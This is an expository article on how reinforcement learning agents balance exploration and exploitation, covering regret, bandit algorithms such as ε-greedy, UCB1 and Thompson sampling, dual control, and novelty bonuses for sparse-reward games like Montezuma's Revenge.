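# How learning agents balance exploration and exploitation, and how constraints set the balance

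## What the trade-off is and what a bad balance costs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. A learner acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour so that the number tends to rise. Nobody tells it which action would have been best, so it can find out what an action is worth only by taking it. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best now, and exploration means choosing another one whose result may teach the learner something. Exploring uses up turns that the learner could have spent on an action that already scores well, so it has to choose how much of each to do. This choice is called the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

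Living things face this trade-off too. Cohen, McClure and Yu (2007), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, describe it in fungi and ant colonies. Fungi can concentrate their growth at one site or send out threads to sample food further away, and ant colonies look over several nest sites before settling on one. They note that the name for the trade-off comes from machine learning theorists.

### Agents, rewards and two standard settings

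The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything it acts on. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which usually gives each action a probability. Reward is the number the agent is trained to increase. Value is the reward the agent expects from an option or situation, including later reward.

Later rewards usually count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the standard method, which multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each additional step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away adds 0.86 to the value of the present situation, and one 17 steps away adds 0.84. With γ at 0, the agent considers only the next reward and has no reason to learn anything for later use.

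The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slang "one-armed bandit" for a slot machine. An agent has a certain number of pulls to spend on several machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. Pulling a machine does not alter it, so the agent faces the same choice every round and only the agent's knowledge changes. The choice is hard because each pull gives information about only one machine. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, compare the agent to a doctor, who sees how a patient responds to the treatment given but not how the same patient would have responded to another.

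In a Markov decision process, actions also change the agent's situation, called its state. The reward and the next state depend on the current state and the action, usually with some randomness, but not on anything that happened earlier. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that takes action 2 in state 65, receives 7 units of reward and lands in state 15. Its next action loses it 4 units and returns it to state 65, where it takes action 2 again but receives 5 units and lands in state 44. A bandit is the special case with only one state. With more states, an action can be worth taking for where it leads, even if it earns no reward itself, and an agent may have to take many unrewarded steps in a row before it learns that a state is worth reaching.

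### How to count the loss

The usual measure of a bad balance is regret: the reward lost, in total, compared with always choosing the best option. For a bandit played over T rounds,

Regret(T) = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

where μ* is the average payout of the best machine and μ_t is the average payout of the machine the agent chose in round t. The formula uses true averages, so a lucky pull on a poor machine still counts as a loss. Kaelbling and colleagues prefer regret to measures of how fast an agent reaches good behaviour, because an agent can rush to the right answer and run up needless losses on the way. Regret counts those losses wherever they fall.

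Regret compares the agent with a player who knew the answer from the start, so some regret is unavoidable. According to *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014), it must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. An agent near that limit loses less and less per round, because a logarithm grows more slowly as the rounds add up. Regret that grows in a straight line is a sign of real trouble, because the agent is still losing as much per round after a million rounds as it did after a hundred.

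### Never exploring and never settling

An agent chooses between two machines, one that pays 1 unit with probability 0.6 and another that pays 1 unit with probability 0.4. It tries each once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far. The better machine fails on its single trial with probability 0.4, and the worse one pays on its trial with probability 0.4, so both happen with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The better machine then has an average of zero, and the worse machine's average stays above zero because it has paid at least once, so the agent never tries the better machine again. It loses 0.2 units per round on average, or about 200 units in the first thousand rounds.

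The figure of 16 percent is a minimum, because a tie on the first two trials can also lead the agent to settle on the worse machine. If both machines fail, for instance, the agent may happen to try the worse one next and see it pay. Foster and Rakhlin give a similar example with an option that always pays 0.5 and a better one that pays 1 with probability 3/4. One time in four, the better option pays nothing on its first trial, and the agent never tries it again. They attribute the failure to the agent not seeing what the options it didn't choose would have paid. If it saw every option's result in every round, always picking the one with the highest average would work well.

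*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes the same lock-in, but also settings with very many machines in which purely greedy agents do nearly as well as possible. A greedy agent there drops one disappointing machine after another, so it samples many of them without an explicit rule for exploring. It may well drop the best machine, but it probably ends up on one almost as good because there are so many, whereas with only two machines the other may be much worse.

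The agent can also make the opposite mistake and explore too much. Suppose it keeps good records of the 0.6 and 0.4 machines, but ignores them in one round out of ten and picks at random. Half of those random picks land on the worse machine and lose 0.2 units each, so the agent loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01 units per round on average. That loss is small over the first hundred rounds, when the agent has little data. After a million rounds it adds up to about 10,000 units, nearly all lost after the agent already knew which machine was better.

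Foster and Rakhlin put the two faults into one expression. For an agent that picks at random in a fraction ε of its rounds, among A options over T rounds, regret is at most about

√(A × T / ε) + ε × T

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. The square root covers mistakes that come from poor estimates, and it shrinks as the agent explores more. The term ε × T is the price of the random picks themselves. The sum is smallest when ε is proportional to the cube root of A/T. An agent that expects to play a thousand times longer should therefore explore in a tenth as large a share of its rounds, which still comes to a hundred times as many exploratory picks. Advice to explore more in a long game and advice to let exploration fade are both correct, since one concerns the number of trials and the other their share.

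### What the right balance depends on

Time matters because an agent needs later rounds to recover the reward it gives up by exploring. Suppose one machine reliably gives a reward of 0.6 per round, and an untried machine gives 1 every round with probability 0.3 and otherwise always gives 0. One pull of the untried machine shows which kind it is. That pull gives 0.3 on average, which is 0.3 less than the reliable machine. With probability 0.3, the agent can then switch and gain an extra 0.4 in every later round, for an average gain of 0.12 per round. The trial therefore raises the expected total reward if at least three rounds follow it. With fewer rounds left, the agent should stay with the reliable machine.

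Experimenters use the same logic on people. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* uses games that give participants either one free choice or six. Trying the lesser-known option early in a six-choice game can improve later choices, but what participants learn from a single choice can't help them. Cohen and colleagues report that people explore more when a task has more time left. They also describe an experiment in which birds fed at two posts with fixed chances of food and stopped switching between them at close to the mathematically optimal moment. The experimenters thought the birds were more likely to be following a simple rule of thumb than doing the mathematics.

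When the world changes, what an agent knows about a neglected option goes out of date. If the 0.6 and 0.4 machines trade places after 500 rounds, an agent that has settled on the formerly better machine now earns 0.4 per round. The drop is slow to show in its long record, and after another 500 rounds the machine's average is still about 0.5. The agent that kept making random picks, which were wasteful while nothing changed, has a chance of noticing the switch. Ordinary regret is also the wrong measure here, since no single option is best throughout. Murphy describes a version called dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy at each moment. How much an agent needs to check other options depends on how fast things change, which it usually has to learn as well. Cohen and colleagues write that no generally optimal solution to the trade-off is known, and that one may not exist.

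Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A bad pull on a slot machine wastes one round, while a bad treatment harms a patient and a bad movement can wreck a robot. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) distinguishes tasks that restart repeatedly under the same conditions, where fairly simple exploration can succeed, from a single trial that never restarts. In a single trial, the agent may be unable to return to situations it knows. Regret captures this difference poorly because it is a sum, so a thousand losses of one unit count the same as one loss of a thousand. A designer who finds the single large loss intolerable has to specify that separately.

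### Random and directed exploration

Agents can also explore the same amount in different ways. In random exploration, the agent's choices vary without being aimed at any particular unknown. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* describes this as adding noise to the value of each option before the agent picks the highest total. For example, a diner who usually picks a familiar restaurant will sometimes pick an untried one because the noise changed which total was higher. The agent doesn't need to track what it does and doesn't know, and it can still come close to the best possible performance if the amount of noise is right.

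Directed exploration means preferring options because they are uncertain or new, while random exploration comes from noise in an agent's choices. Suppose an agent has tried one slot machine three times and another only once, and both have paid the same on average. A directed explorer picks the machine it has tried once, because another try there will teach it more. Noise alone favours neither machine. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* uses this difference to separate the two kinds of exploration in people. It measures directed exploration by how much more often participants choose the lesser-known option when more choices lie ahead. To measure random exploration, it makes the same comparison for how often they choose the option with the lower average when they know both options equally well.

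The difference matters when correcting a bad balance, because more noise sends an agent back to options it already knows are poor, while a preference for the unknown fades as the unknowns run out. But that preference only works if the agent can usefully estimate how much it doesn't know. This is easy with two slot machines and a count of the pulls on each, and much harder when the agent almost never meets the same situation twice.

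### Dual control and the case for constraints

Control engineers faced this problem early. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced the idea of a controller with two jobs. Feldbaum (1964), in *On a class of dual control learning systems*, described it as combining trial actions, taken to learn, with directive actions that bring the machine to the required state. Rantzer, in *Dual Control Revisited*, summarizes this as "probing as well as directing". He also points out that in control, unlike in a bandit problem, an action can affect what the controller can learn later.

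Klenske and Hennig show with a very small example why neither job can be left to look after itself. A controller wants to bring a quantity x to zero by applying a signal u. The next value of x is a·x + b·u plus some noise, and the controller does not know b, the strength of its own influence. It has only an estimate m, with variance σ². If it treats the estimate as the truth, the best signal is

u = −a·m·x / (U + m²)

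where U is the price of control effort. Such a controller never probes on purpose, and when its estimate is poor it can overshoot badly. A more careful controller minimises the expected cost of the next step, given its uncertainty, and arrives at

u = −a·m·x / (U + m² + σ²).

The added σ² makes the control signal smaller when b is more uncertain. With m and U both equal to 1, a variance of 98 cuts the signal to a fiftieth of what it would be with no variance. But a faint signal produces hardly any evidence about b, so the variance stays high and the next signal is faint too. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, in which the controller is so cautious that it barely acts or learns, however far x is from its target.

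Feldbaum's remedy was to treat the unknown b as part of the state, so that a plan accounts for how each action will affect what the controller later knows. In Klenske and Hennig's calculation, planning just two steps ahead moves the best first signal from zero to a value on either side of it, because a deliberate nudge now makes the second step better. This approach settles the trade-off exactly in principle, but as *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) notes, the exact calculation is feasible only for relatively small problems.

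Designers who cannot compute the right balance often impose limits instead. Some limits keep exploration going. Klenske and Hennig mention dual controllers with a minimum control signal, which keeps a cautious controller from ceasing to act, and others with a maximum variance. Other limits contain the harm from exploration, for instance by keeping a robot away from places it could not return from, and so account for what a sum of losses leaves out. Rantzer's history of self-adjusting flight controllers, which engineers first flew without a supporting theory, includes the crash of an X-15 rocket plane in November 1967. The two kinds of limit can conflict, because a boundary tight enough to prevent every accident may also rule out the trials that would have shown where the danger begins.

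## Choosing an exploration rule when there are few options

Suppose option A has given a reward 6 times in 10 tries and option B once in 2. A looks slightly better, with an average of 0.6 against 0.5, but two tries are very little evidence about B. Depending on which standard exploration rule the agent uses, the chance that it picks B next ranges from 5 percent to 100 percent.

### Explore-then-commit

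The simplest rule splits the game into two phases. The agent tries each option n times, then takes the one with the higher average in every remaining round. With two options whose true averages differ by a gap Δ, the expected regret over T rounds is

n × Δ + (T − 2n) × Δ × P(wrong)

where P(wrong) is the chance that the worse option has the higher average when exploring ends. Take two machines with pay rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and a game of 10,000 rounds. Ten tries each leave a 19 percent chance of committing to the worse machine, and the expected regret is about 370. A hundred tries each cost 20 rewards but cut the chance of error to about 0.2 percent, which brings the regret down to about 24. A thousand tries each cost 200 rewards and gain almost nothing more.

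A hundred tries is a good choice here only because the gap is 0.2, and an agent rarely knows the gap. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) concludes that there is no reasonable way to fix n without knowing it. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the worst-case regret of any plan with a fixed exploration phase grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), whereas better rules keep it close to √T.

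Garivier and his co-authors consider a company that tests two website layouts for a while and then shows the winner for the rest of the month. They calculate the long-run regret over T choices when rewards have normally distributed noise of variance 1 and the layouts' average rewards differ by Δ. If the company knows Δ, testing for the best fixed number of tries leads to a regret of about 4 ln T / Δ. Stopping the test as soon as the evidence is strong enough reduces this to ln T / Δ, and never committing reduces it to ln T / (2Δ). If the company doesn't know Δ, the best strategy that commits still has twice the regret of the best one that doesn't, because an agent that has committed can't switch when an option that looked good early later disappoints.

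These limits apply when the agent tries the two options equally often before it commits. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) points out that if any pattern of tries counted as exploring, a rule that never commits would also qualify as explore-then-commit, and the extra loss would disappear. Explore-then-commit remains common in clinical trials and marketing, where results often arrive in batches and the agent can't adjust after every try. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) examines whether adding more stages can recover the lost efficiency.

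### ε-greedy

An ε-greedy agent picks the option with the highest average reward with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random among all the options. With two options and ε = 0.1, it picks the one with the lower average 5 percent of the time, because half of its random picks land on that option.

An agent with a constant ε of 0.1 keeps losing at the rate worked out earlier for the 0.6 and 0.4 machines, which comes to about 100 rewards over 10,000 rounds. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, prove that regret becomes logarithmic if ε shrinks with the round number t according to

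ε = min(1, c × K / (d² × t))

where K is the number of options, c is a constant (a value above 5 is enough) and d is a number no larger than the gap between the best option and the next best. The designer therefore needs to know something about the gap.

The shrinking schedule also takes many rounds to outperform a constant ε. With c at about 5 and d at 0.2, the agent picks entirely at random for the first 250 rounds, and ε falls to 2.5 percent by round 10,000. By then the agent has lost about 117 rewards to random picks, more than it would have lost with a constant ε of 0.1. After a million rounds, it has lost about 230 with the shrinking schedule, compared with about 10,000 with the constant ε.

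Auer and his co-authors simulated seven sets of reward rates for 100,000 rounds each. ε-greedy with a well-tuned, shrinking ε did best on almost all of them, but no single value of the tuning constant c worked well on every set, and results got worse quickly when c was poorly tuned. The rule did poorly when there were several inferior options of very different quality, because it spreads its random picks evenly over all of them. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The agent has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with 2 successes. The second option has almost no chance of being the best, but ε-greedy explores it as often as the third.

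### Softmax

Softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, makes the chance of each pick depend on the averages themselves:

P(j) = exp(m_j / τ) / [exp(m_1 / τ) + … + exp(m_K / τ)]

where m_j is the average of option j so far and τ is the temperature. A τ near zero makes the agent greedy, and a very large τ makes it pick evenly. With τ = 0.1, the chance of B is e⁵ / (e⁶ + e⁵), or about 27 percent. If B's average were 0.1 instead of 0.5, its chance would be under 1 percent. Softmax therefore wastes fewer picks on options that look hopeless, whether or not the agent has tried them often enough to be sure.

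*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) points out that the formula ignores how reliable each average is. At a constant τ of 0.1, an agent that knew the pay rates of 0.6 and 0.4 exactly would still pick the worse machine 12 percent of the time and lose about 240 rewards in 10,000 rounds.

Lowering τ over time helps less than one might expect. Cesa-Bianchi and his co-authors show that τ has to fall about as fast as Δ / ln t, or the agent will pick the worse option too often even with perfect estimates. But if τ is below 1 / (2 ln t) from the start, a few unlucky tries can make the agent settle on the worse option for good. With a gap of 0.2, the first condition requires a τ of about 0.2 / ln t, which is already below the 0.5 / ln t threshold, so an agent that lowers τ steadily enough to meet the first condition runs the second risk. Keeping τ high for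 a set period and then dropping it sharply avoids both problems, but the designer has to know the gap and the length of the game to set the period. Cesa-Bianchi and his co-authors conclude that ordinary softmax is no better than ε-greedy at keeping regret low.

They also offer a repair. Softmax is equivalent to exploring by adding noise of the same typical size to every option's estimated value. The repaired version divides each option's noise by the square root of its number of tries, so well-tested options vary less. Its regret grows at most like K × (ln T)² / Δ, and the designer doesn't need to know Δ or T.

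In practice the flaw can matter less. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* uses a fixed τ in its experiments because earlier tests found no practical advantage in lowering it over time. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) shows that softmax can do nearly as well as a greedy agent when very many options are close to the best, but that doesn't help when there are only two or three options.

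### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how much any good rule must lose. Take an option that pays with probability p in a game where the best option pays with probability p*. In the long run, the agent must try the inferior option at least about

ln T / kl(p, p*)

times, where

kl(p, q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

This last quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another. The bound applies to rules that keep regret low whatever the pay rates are. It has to exclude rules such as "always pick A", which has no regret when A is best.

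Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, give a short proof that compares two possible worlds. In one, the machines pay 0.6 and 0.4 on average. In the other, the second machine pays slightly more than 0.6. A good agent must almost always choose the better machine in both worlds. It can learn which world it is in only by trying the second machine, and each try provides about kl(0.4, 0.6) = 0.081 units of evidence on average. The agent needs about ln T units in total, because the probability of a mistake that lasts for the rest of the game must be kept to around 1/T.

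For 10,000 rounds, ln T is 9.21, so the agent has to try the worse machine about 114 times. Each try loses 0.2 rewards on average, so the leading term of the loss is about 23 rewards, compared with a loss of about 100 for a constant ε of 0.1.

The bound is asymptotic, so it describes very long games and can be badly wrong for short ones. For a game of 20 rounds, the same formula gives a minimum of 37 tries of the worse machine. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz describe three phases, in which regret grows almost in a straight line while the agent can't yet tell the options apart, then passes through a transition, and becomes logarithmic only at the end. In many applications the game finishes before the last phase begins. They also simulated six options with pay rates between 0.005 and 0.05, and the regret of a good rule stayed below the bound unless the game was extremely long. A regret of 23 after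 10,000 rounds is therefore a useful reference point, but not a strict minimum.

### UCB1

UCB1 stands for upper confidence bound. The agent tries every option once, and from then on picks the one with the highest score

m_j + √(2 × ln t / n_j)

where n_j is the number of times it has tried option j and t is the total number of tries so far. The square root is an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as the agent tries the option and grows slowly while it tries others. After 12 tries, A scores 0.6 + 0.70 = 1.30 and B scores 0.5 + 1.58 = 2.08, so the agent picks B with certainty. If B then failed three times in a row, the agent would go back to A.

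The bonus is large enough that an option's true average very rarely exceeds its score. For a given number of tries, the probability is at most 1/t⁴, or about 1 in 20,000 at t = 12. An agent that follows the highest score either finds a good option or gets evidence that brings the score down. Once it has tried an inferior option about 8 × ln T / Δ² times, the bonus is less than half the gap and is no longer enough to make that option look best. From this, Auer and his co-authors derive a limit on regret that holds after any number of rounds, not just in the long run:

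8 × (sum of ln T / Δ_j over the inferior options) + (1 + π²/3) × (sum of all the gaps).

The designer doesn't need to know the gaps to use the rule, only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. But the guarantee is loose: for the 0.6 and 0.4 machines, it limits the loss to about 369 after 10,000 rounds, which is too high to show that the rule beats ε-greedy with a constant ε of 0.1. After a million rounds, the limit is about 553, while ε-greedy has lost 10,000.

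UCB1 tends to explore too much because its bonus has to be large enough for every possible distribution of rewards. Auer and colleagues tested a version that uses the variance of each option's rewards. It did much better in nearly all their experiments, but they couldn't prove a regret bound for it. Another version, KL-UCB, replaces the square-root bonus with one based on the KL divergence and reaches the Lai–Robbins rate.

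### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed the rule now called Thompson sampling for allocating patients to two treatments. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's average reward. In each round, it draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw.

For options that either pay or don't, the usual starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every pay rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the distribution becomes Beta(s + 1, f + 1). Here this gives Beta(7, 5) for A and Beta(2, 2) for B. The chance that a draw from Beta(2, 2) exceeds a given x is 1 − 3x² + 2x³. Under A's distribution, the averages of x² and x³ are 14/39 and 3/13, so the chance that B has the higher draw is

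1 − 3 × 14/39 + 2 × 3/13 = 5/13,

or about 38 percent. This is also the probability that B really is the better option, given the data and the prior. In the three-option example from Russo and colleagues, the agent picks the options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It explores the third option and leaves the second alone.

Researchers largely ignored Thompson sampling for decades, partly because nobody had shown how well it performs. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that it reaches the Lai–Robbins rate for options that either give a reward or don't. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) adds a worst-case limit on lost reward of order √(K × T × ln T), close to √(K × T), the best any rule can achieve. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran it for 10,000 rounds on two pairs of options, one with reward probabilities of 0.2 and 0.25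 and the other with 0.8 and 0.9. It lost much less reward than UCB1-style exploration and less than KL-UCB.

The designer has to choose a prior, and a confident but wrong prior can delay learning for a long time. The rule also doesn't depend on how many rounds are left, so it would still pick B 38 percent of the time in the last round, when new information is worthless.

### What each rule takes into account

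To show which facts affect each rule, the table gives each rule's chance of choosing B next for three records: the original, one with ten times as many tries and the same averages, and one in which A has given a reward 9 times in 10.

| Rule | A 6/10, B 1/2 | A 60/100, B 10/20 | A 9/10, B 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 27% | 27% | 2% |
| Thompson sampling, uniform priors | 38% | 20% | 9% |
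| UCB1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ε-greedy depends only on which average is highest. Softmax also depends on how far apart the averages are, but not on the number of tries behind them. Thompson sampling responds to both. UCB1 does too, although the table hides it because the rule has no randomness. With ten times the data, B's lead in the scores falls from 0.77 to 0.28.

ε-greedy and softmax use random exploration, and UCB1 uses directed exploration. Thompson sampling mixes the two, since its choices are random but vary more when the agent is uncertain. Psychologists fit similar formulas to people's choices to find out which kind of exploration people use.

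### The Gittins index and short games

None of these formulas says what information is worth, which depends on how long the agent can use it. The Gittins index does. It is the highest price per round that an agent should be willing to pay to play an option, if it can stop whenever it likes. With a discount factor γ, the index is the largest value, over all possible rules for when to stop, of

(expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted number of rounds before stopping).

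The untried machine from the earlier example has a 0.3 probability of always paying 1, and otherwise it never pays. The best plan is to try it once and stop if it pays nothing. With γ = 0.9, a machine that always pays is worth 10 in total, so the index is 0.3 × 10 / (0.3 × 10 + 0.7), or about 0.81. The agent should therefore try this machine rather than one that reliably pays 0.6.

John Gittins proved in 1979 that always choosing the option with the highest index is the best policy when the game never ends, future rewards are discounted by the same factor each round and the agent's prior is right. The agent can work out each option's index separately, without planning for all the options together. But the best policy for discounted reward can have high regret. If the reliable machine paid 0.85, the agent would never try the other one, and with probability 0.3 it would miss out on 0.15 per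 round forever.

*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) studies a version of the index for games with a fixed end, where the index depends on the number of rounds left. With m rounds left, the untried machine has an index of 0.3m / (0.3m + 0.7). That is 0.56 with three rounds left and 0.63 with four, which agrees with the earlier calculation for a reliable 0.6 machine. As the end approaches, the index falls towards the plain average, whereas UCB1's bonus for a neglected option keeps growing. The finite version is no longer exactly optimal, but Lattimore proves that its regret is of the same order as UCB1's for normally distributed rewards. In his experiments, an approximation of it beat both UCB1 and Thompson sampling.

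When a game is very short, a computer can find the best plan by working backwards from the last round. With two options that each either succeed or fail, a game of 100 rounds has about 4.6 million possible records of successes and failures, which is manageable, but with five options the number rises to about 47 trillion.

### When pay rates drift

All the guarantees so far assume that pay rates stay the same. If they drift, a rule that has nearly stopped exploring may miss the change. UCB1 never stops exploring completely, but it becomes very slow to recheck options. If the agent leaves an option alone between rounds 10,000 and 20,000, that option's bonus grows by less than 4 percent.

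One remedy is for the agent to forget old results, either by averaging only its most recent rounds or by multiplying every success and failure count by a number such as 0.99 each round. With 0.99, a result loses half its weight in about 69 rounds, and the agent effectively remembers roughly the last 100. Under UCB1 or Thompson sampling, forgetting also restarts exploration, because the count for an option the agent hasn't tried recently shrinks and the uncertainty about that option grows. Under ε-greedy or softmax, forgetting only keeps the averages up to date, so ε or τ has to stay above zero for the agent to keep exploring.

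Constant exploration is wasteful when reward rates are fixed, but it becomes worthwhile when they change. If the 0.6 and 0.4 machines occasionally trade places, an agent with an ε of 0.1 loses about 10 rewards per thousand rounds to exploration, while an agent that misses a swap loses as many in 50 rounds. But a shorter memory makes an agent's estimates noisier. An agent that remembers only 20 rounds will often mistake luck for a change, so the designer needs some idea of how quickly the reward rates change.

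*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) makes no statistical assumptions about the payoffs. Under rules for this setting, the agent chooses at random and usually divides each reward by the probability of choosing that option, to compensate for seeing some options rarely. This protects the agent when payoffs follow no stable pattern, but most problems with steady payoffs need less caution.

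### Which rule to use, and how to spot a bad setting

Thompson sampling is a good default for a few options that either succeed or fail at steady rates. It needs only two counts per option and one random draw from each option's distribution, and it has strong guarantees and good results in tests. UCB1 suits a designer who has no sensible prior or needs choices that anyone can reproduce from the data, and who can tolerate some extra exploration. When results arrive in batches, explore-then-commit is easier to run, preferably with a stopping point that depends on the evidence. The Gittins index is worth the extra computation when the discount rate or the end point is known and each try takes substantial resources.

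ε-greedy is still reasonable when the agent can't estimate its uncertainty, or when pay rates drift and a steady trickle of random picks is useful. Softmax is an alternative if some options are clearly much worse than others, but τ has to match the scale of the rewards. A τ of 0.1 that works for payouts in dollars makes the agent almost completely greedy if someone starts recording them in cents. None of these rules keeps an agent away from an option that could do lasting harm, which takes a separate limit.

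A designer can check the settings by simulating options with known reward rates and plotting total regret against the number of rounds, with rounds on a logarithmic scale so that logarithmic regret appears as a straight line. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer found that when the exploration setting was too low, the curve bent upwards because the agent kept losing reward at a constant rate. When the setting was too high, the line stayed straight but was steep. Any constant ε above zero also makes the curve bend upwards, because the agent never stops picking at random.

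The average over many runs can hide why the regret curve bends upwards. With a constant ε, every run loses at about the same rate, but with too little exploration, most runs may lose almost nothing while a few settle on the worse option and lose heavily. It therefore helps to plot the spread of the runs as well, as Kaufmann and colleagues did with 50,000 runs of a ten-option problem. If reward rates drift, the designer should plot dynamic regret instead. The curve then turns upwards after each change, and the time it takes to level off shows whether the agent is forgetting fast enough.

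## Exploring when rewards are rare and many steps away

An agent enters a corridor with 20 junctions. At each one it can turn left or right, the wrong turn sends it back to the start, and the only reward is at the far end. An agent that turns at random gets through with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million tries. Until it first gets through, it has earned nothing, so it has no evidence that any turn is better than another. Each extra junction doubles the average number of tries it needs.

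An ε-greedy agent can do much worse. If its early estimates happen to be higher for the wrong turn everywhere and ε is 0.1, it turns the right way 5 percent of the time, and the chance of 20 right turns in a row is about 1 in 10²⁶. The agent gets no reward for a lucky turn in the corridor unless all the others are right too, whereas in a bandit it can learn something from a single lucky pick.

Researchers have mostly studied this problem with old Atari video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders, dodges skulls and collects keys, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Reaching the key takes about 70 decisions, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games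 with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026). Random play finds it this often because many different sequences of moves lead there. In the detective game Private Eye, getting an important early item takes about 600 decisions in the correct order.

### Counting visits

A novelty bonus gives the agent something to aim for before it has found any reward. The simplest version depends on n(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

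training reward = task reward + w / √n(s)

where w is the weight of the bonus. With w at 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Because the agent learns values from this sum, a bonus also makes the states on the way to it more valuable. An agent that has once reached the fifth junction therefore has a reason to go back and try the turn it has tried less often, so it can extend its route one junction at a time.

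Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh used counts differently in E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit, 2002). *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) cites E³ as a classic early example of separating exploration from exploitation. The agent treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough to predict the results. If it can earn close to the best possible reward within the known states, it stays there. Otherwise, some plan must have a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state soon, and the agent follows that plan. The number of steps E³ takes grows as a polynomial in the number of states, instead of doubling with each junction.

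Counts fail when the agent sees raw pixels, because it almost never sees exactly the same screen twice. Marc Bellemare and colleagues got around this in 2016 with pseudo-counts. A model estimates how probable a screen is, once before training on it (p) and once after (p′). If these were ordinary frequencies, p would be N/n and p′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

N = p × (1 − p′) / (p′ − p).

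If a screen's predicted probability rises from 0.010 to 0.012 after the agent sees it, the screen counts as having had about five earlier visits, even if the agent had only seen similar screens before. An agent given a bonus for reaching screens with low counts explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and scored up to 6,600 points, at a time when most agents couldn't reliably leave the first room.

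### Curiosity and the noisy TV

A curious agent learns to predict what it will observe next, and its bonus is the size of its mistake:

bonus = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖²

A bonus for prediction error shrinks as events become familiar, which moves the agent on to unfamiliar ones. But the bonus persists if an event is random. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching forever earns a total discounted bonus of 0.25 / 0.01 = 25, which may be more than anything the task offers. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent keeps watching a television that shows static.

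Prediction error contains two kinds of uncertainty, and an agent that uses it to guide exploration confuses them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more experience reduces it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much experience the agent gains.

Burda and colleagues ran into the noisy-TV problem unintentionally in Montezuma's Revenge. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, they used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the player's previous move. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step would carry it across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

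### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues replaced the prediction task with one that always has a right answer. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and the predictor network f̂ learns to copy its output on the observations the agent meets. The bonus is

bonus(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The predictor copies the target well on familiar observations and badly on unfamiliar ones. The screen that shows 0 or 1 no longer attracts the agent, because the predictor soon learns the correct output for both. Static that never repeats is harder to handle, because each pattern is unfamiliar. Mhammedi and Cohan note that RND can keep giving high bonuses to random observations.

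In RND, the agent learns to estimate future bonuses and future task reward separately, then adds the two, because only the bonus estimate should continue past "game over". If the bonus estimate stopped there, the agent would be too reluctant to risk a jump towards a new room. The task reward estimate does stop there, because otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

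RND averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human average of 4,753. One agent trained on the bonus alone found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. But RND earned no positive reward in Pitfall! and rarely finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. That level has four keys and six doors, each door uses up a key, and the last room is behind two doors. To reach it, the agent has to leave easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them, and the bonus for saving its keys was too small to make up for the lost points.

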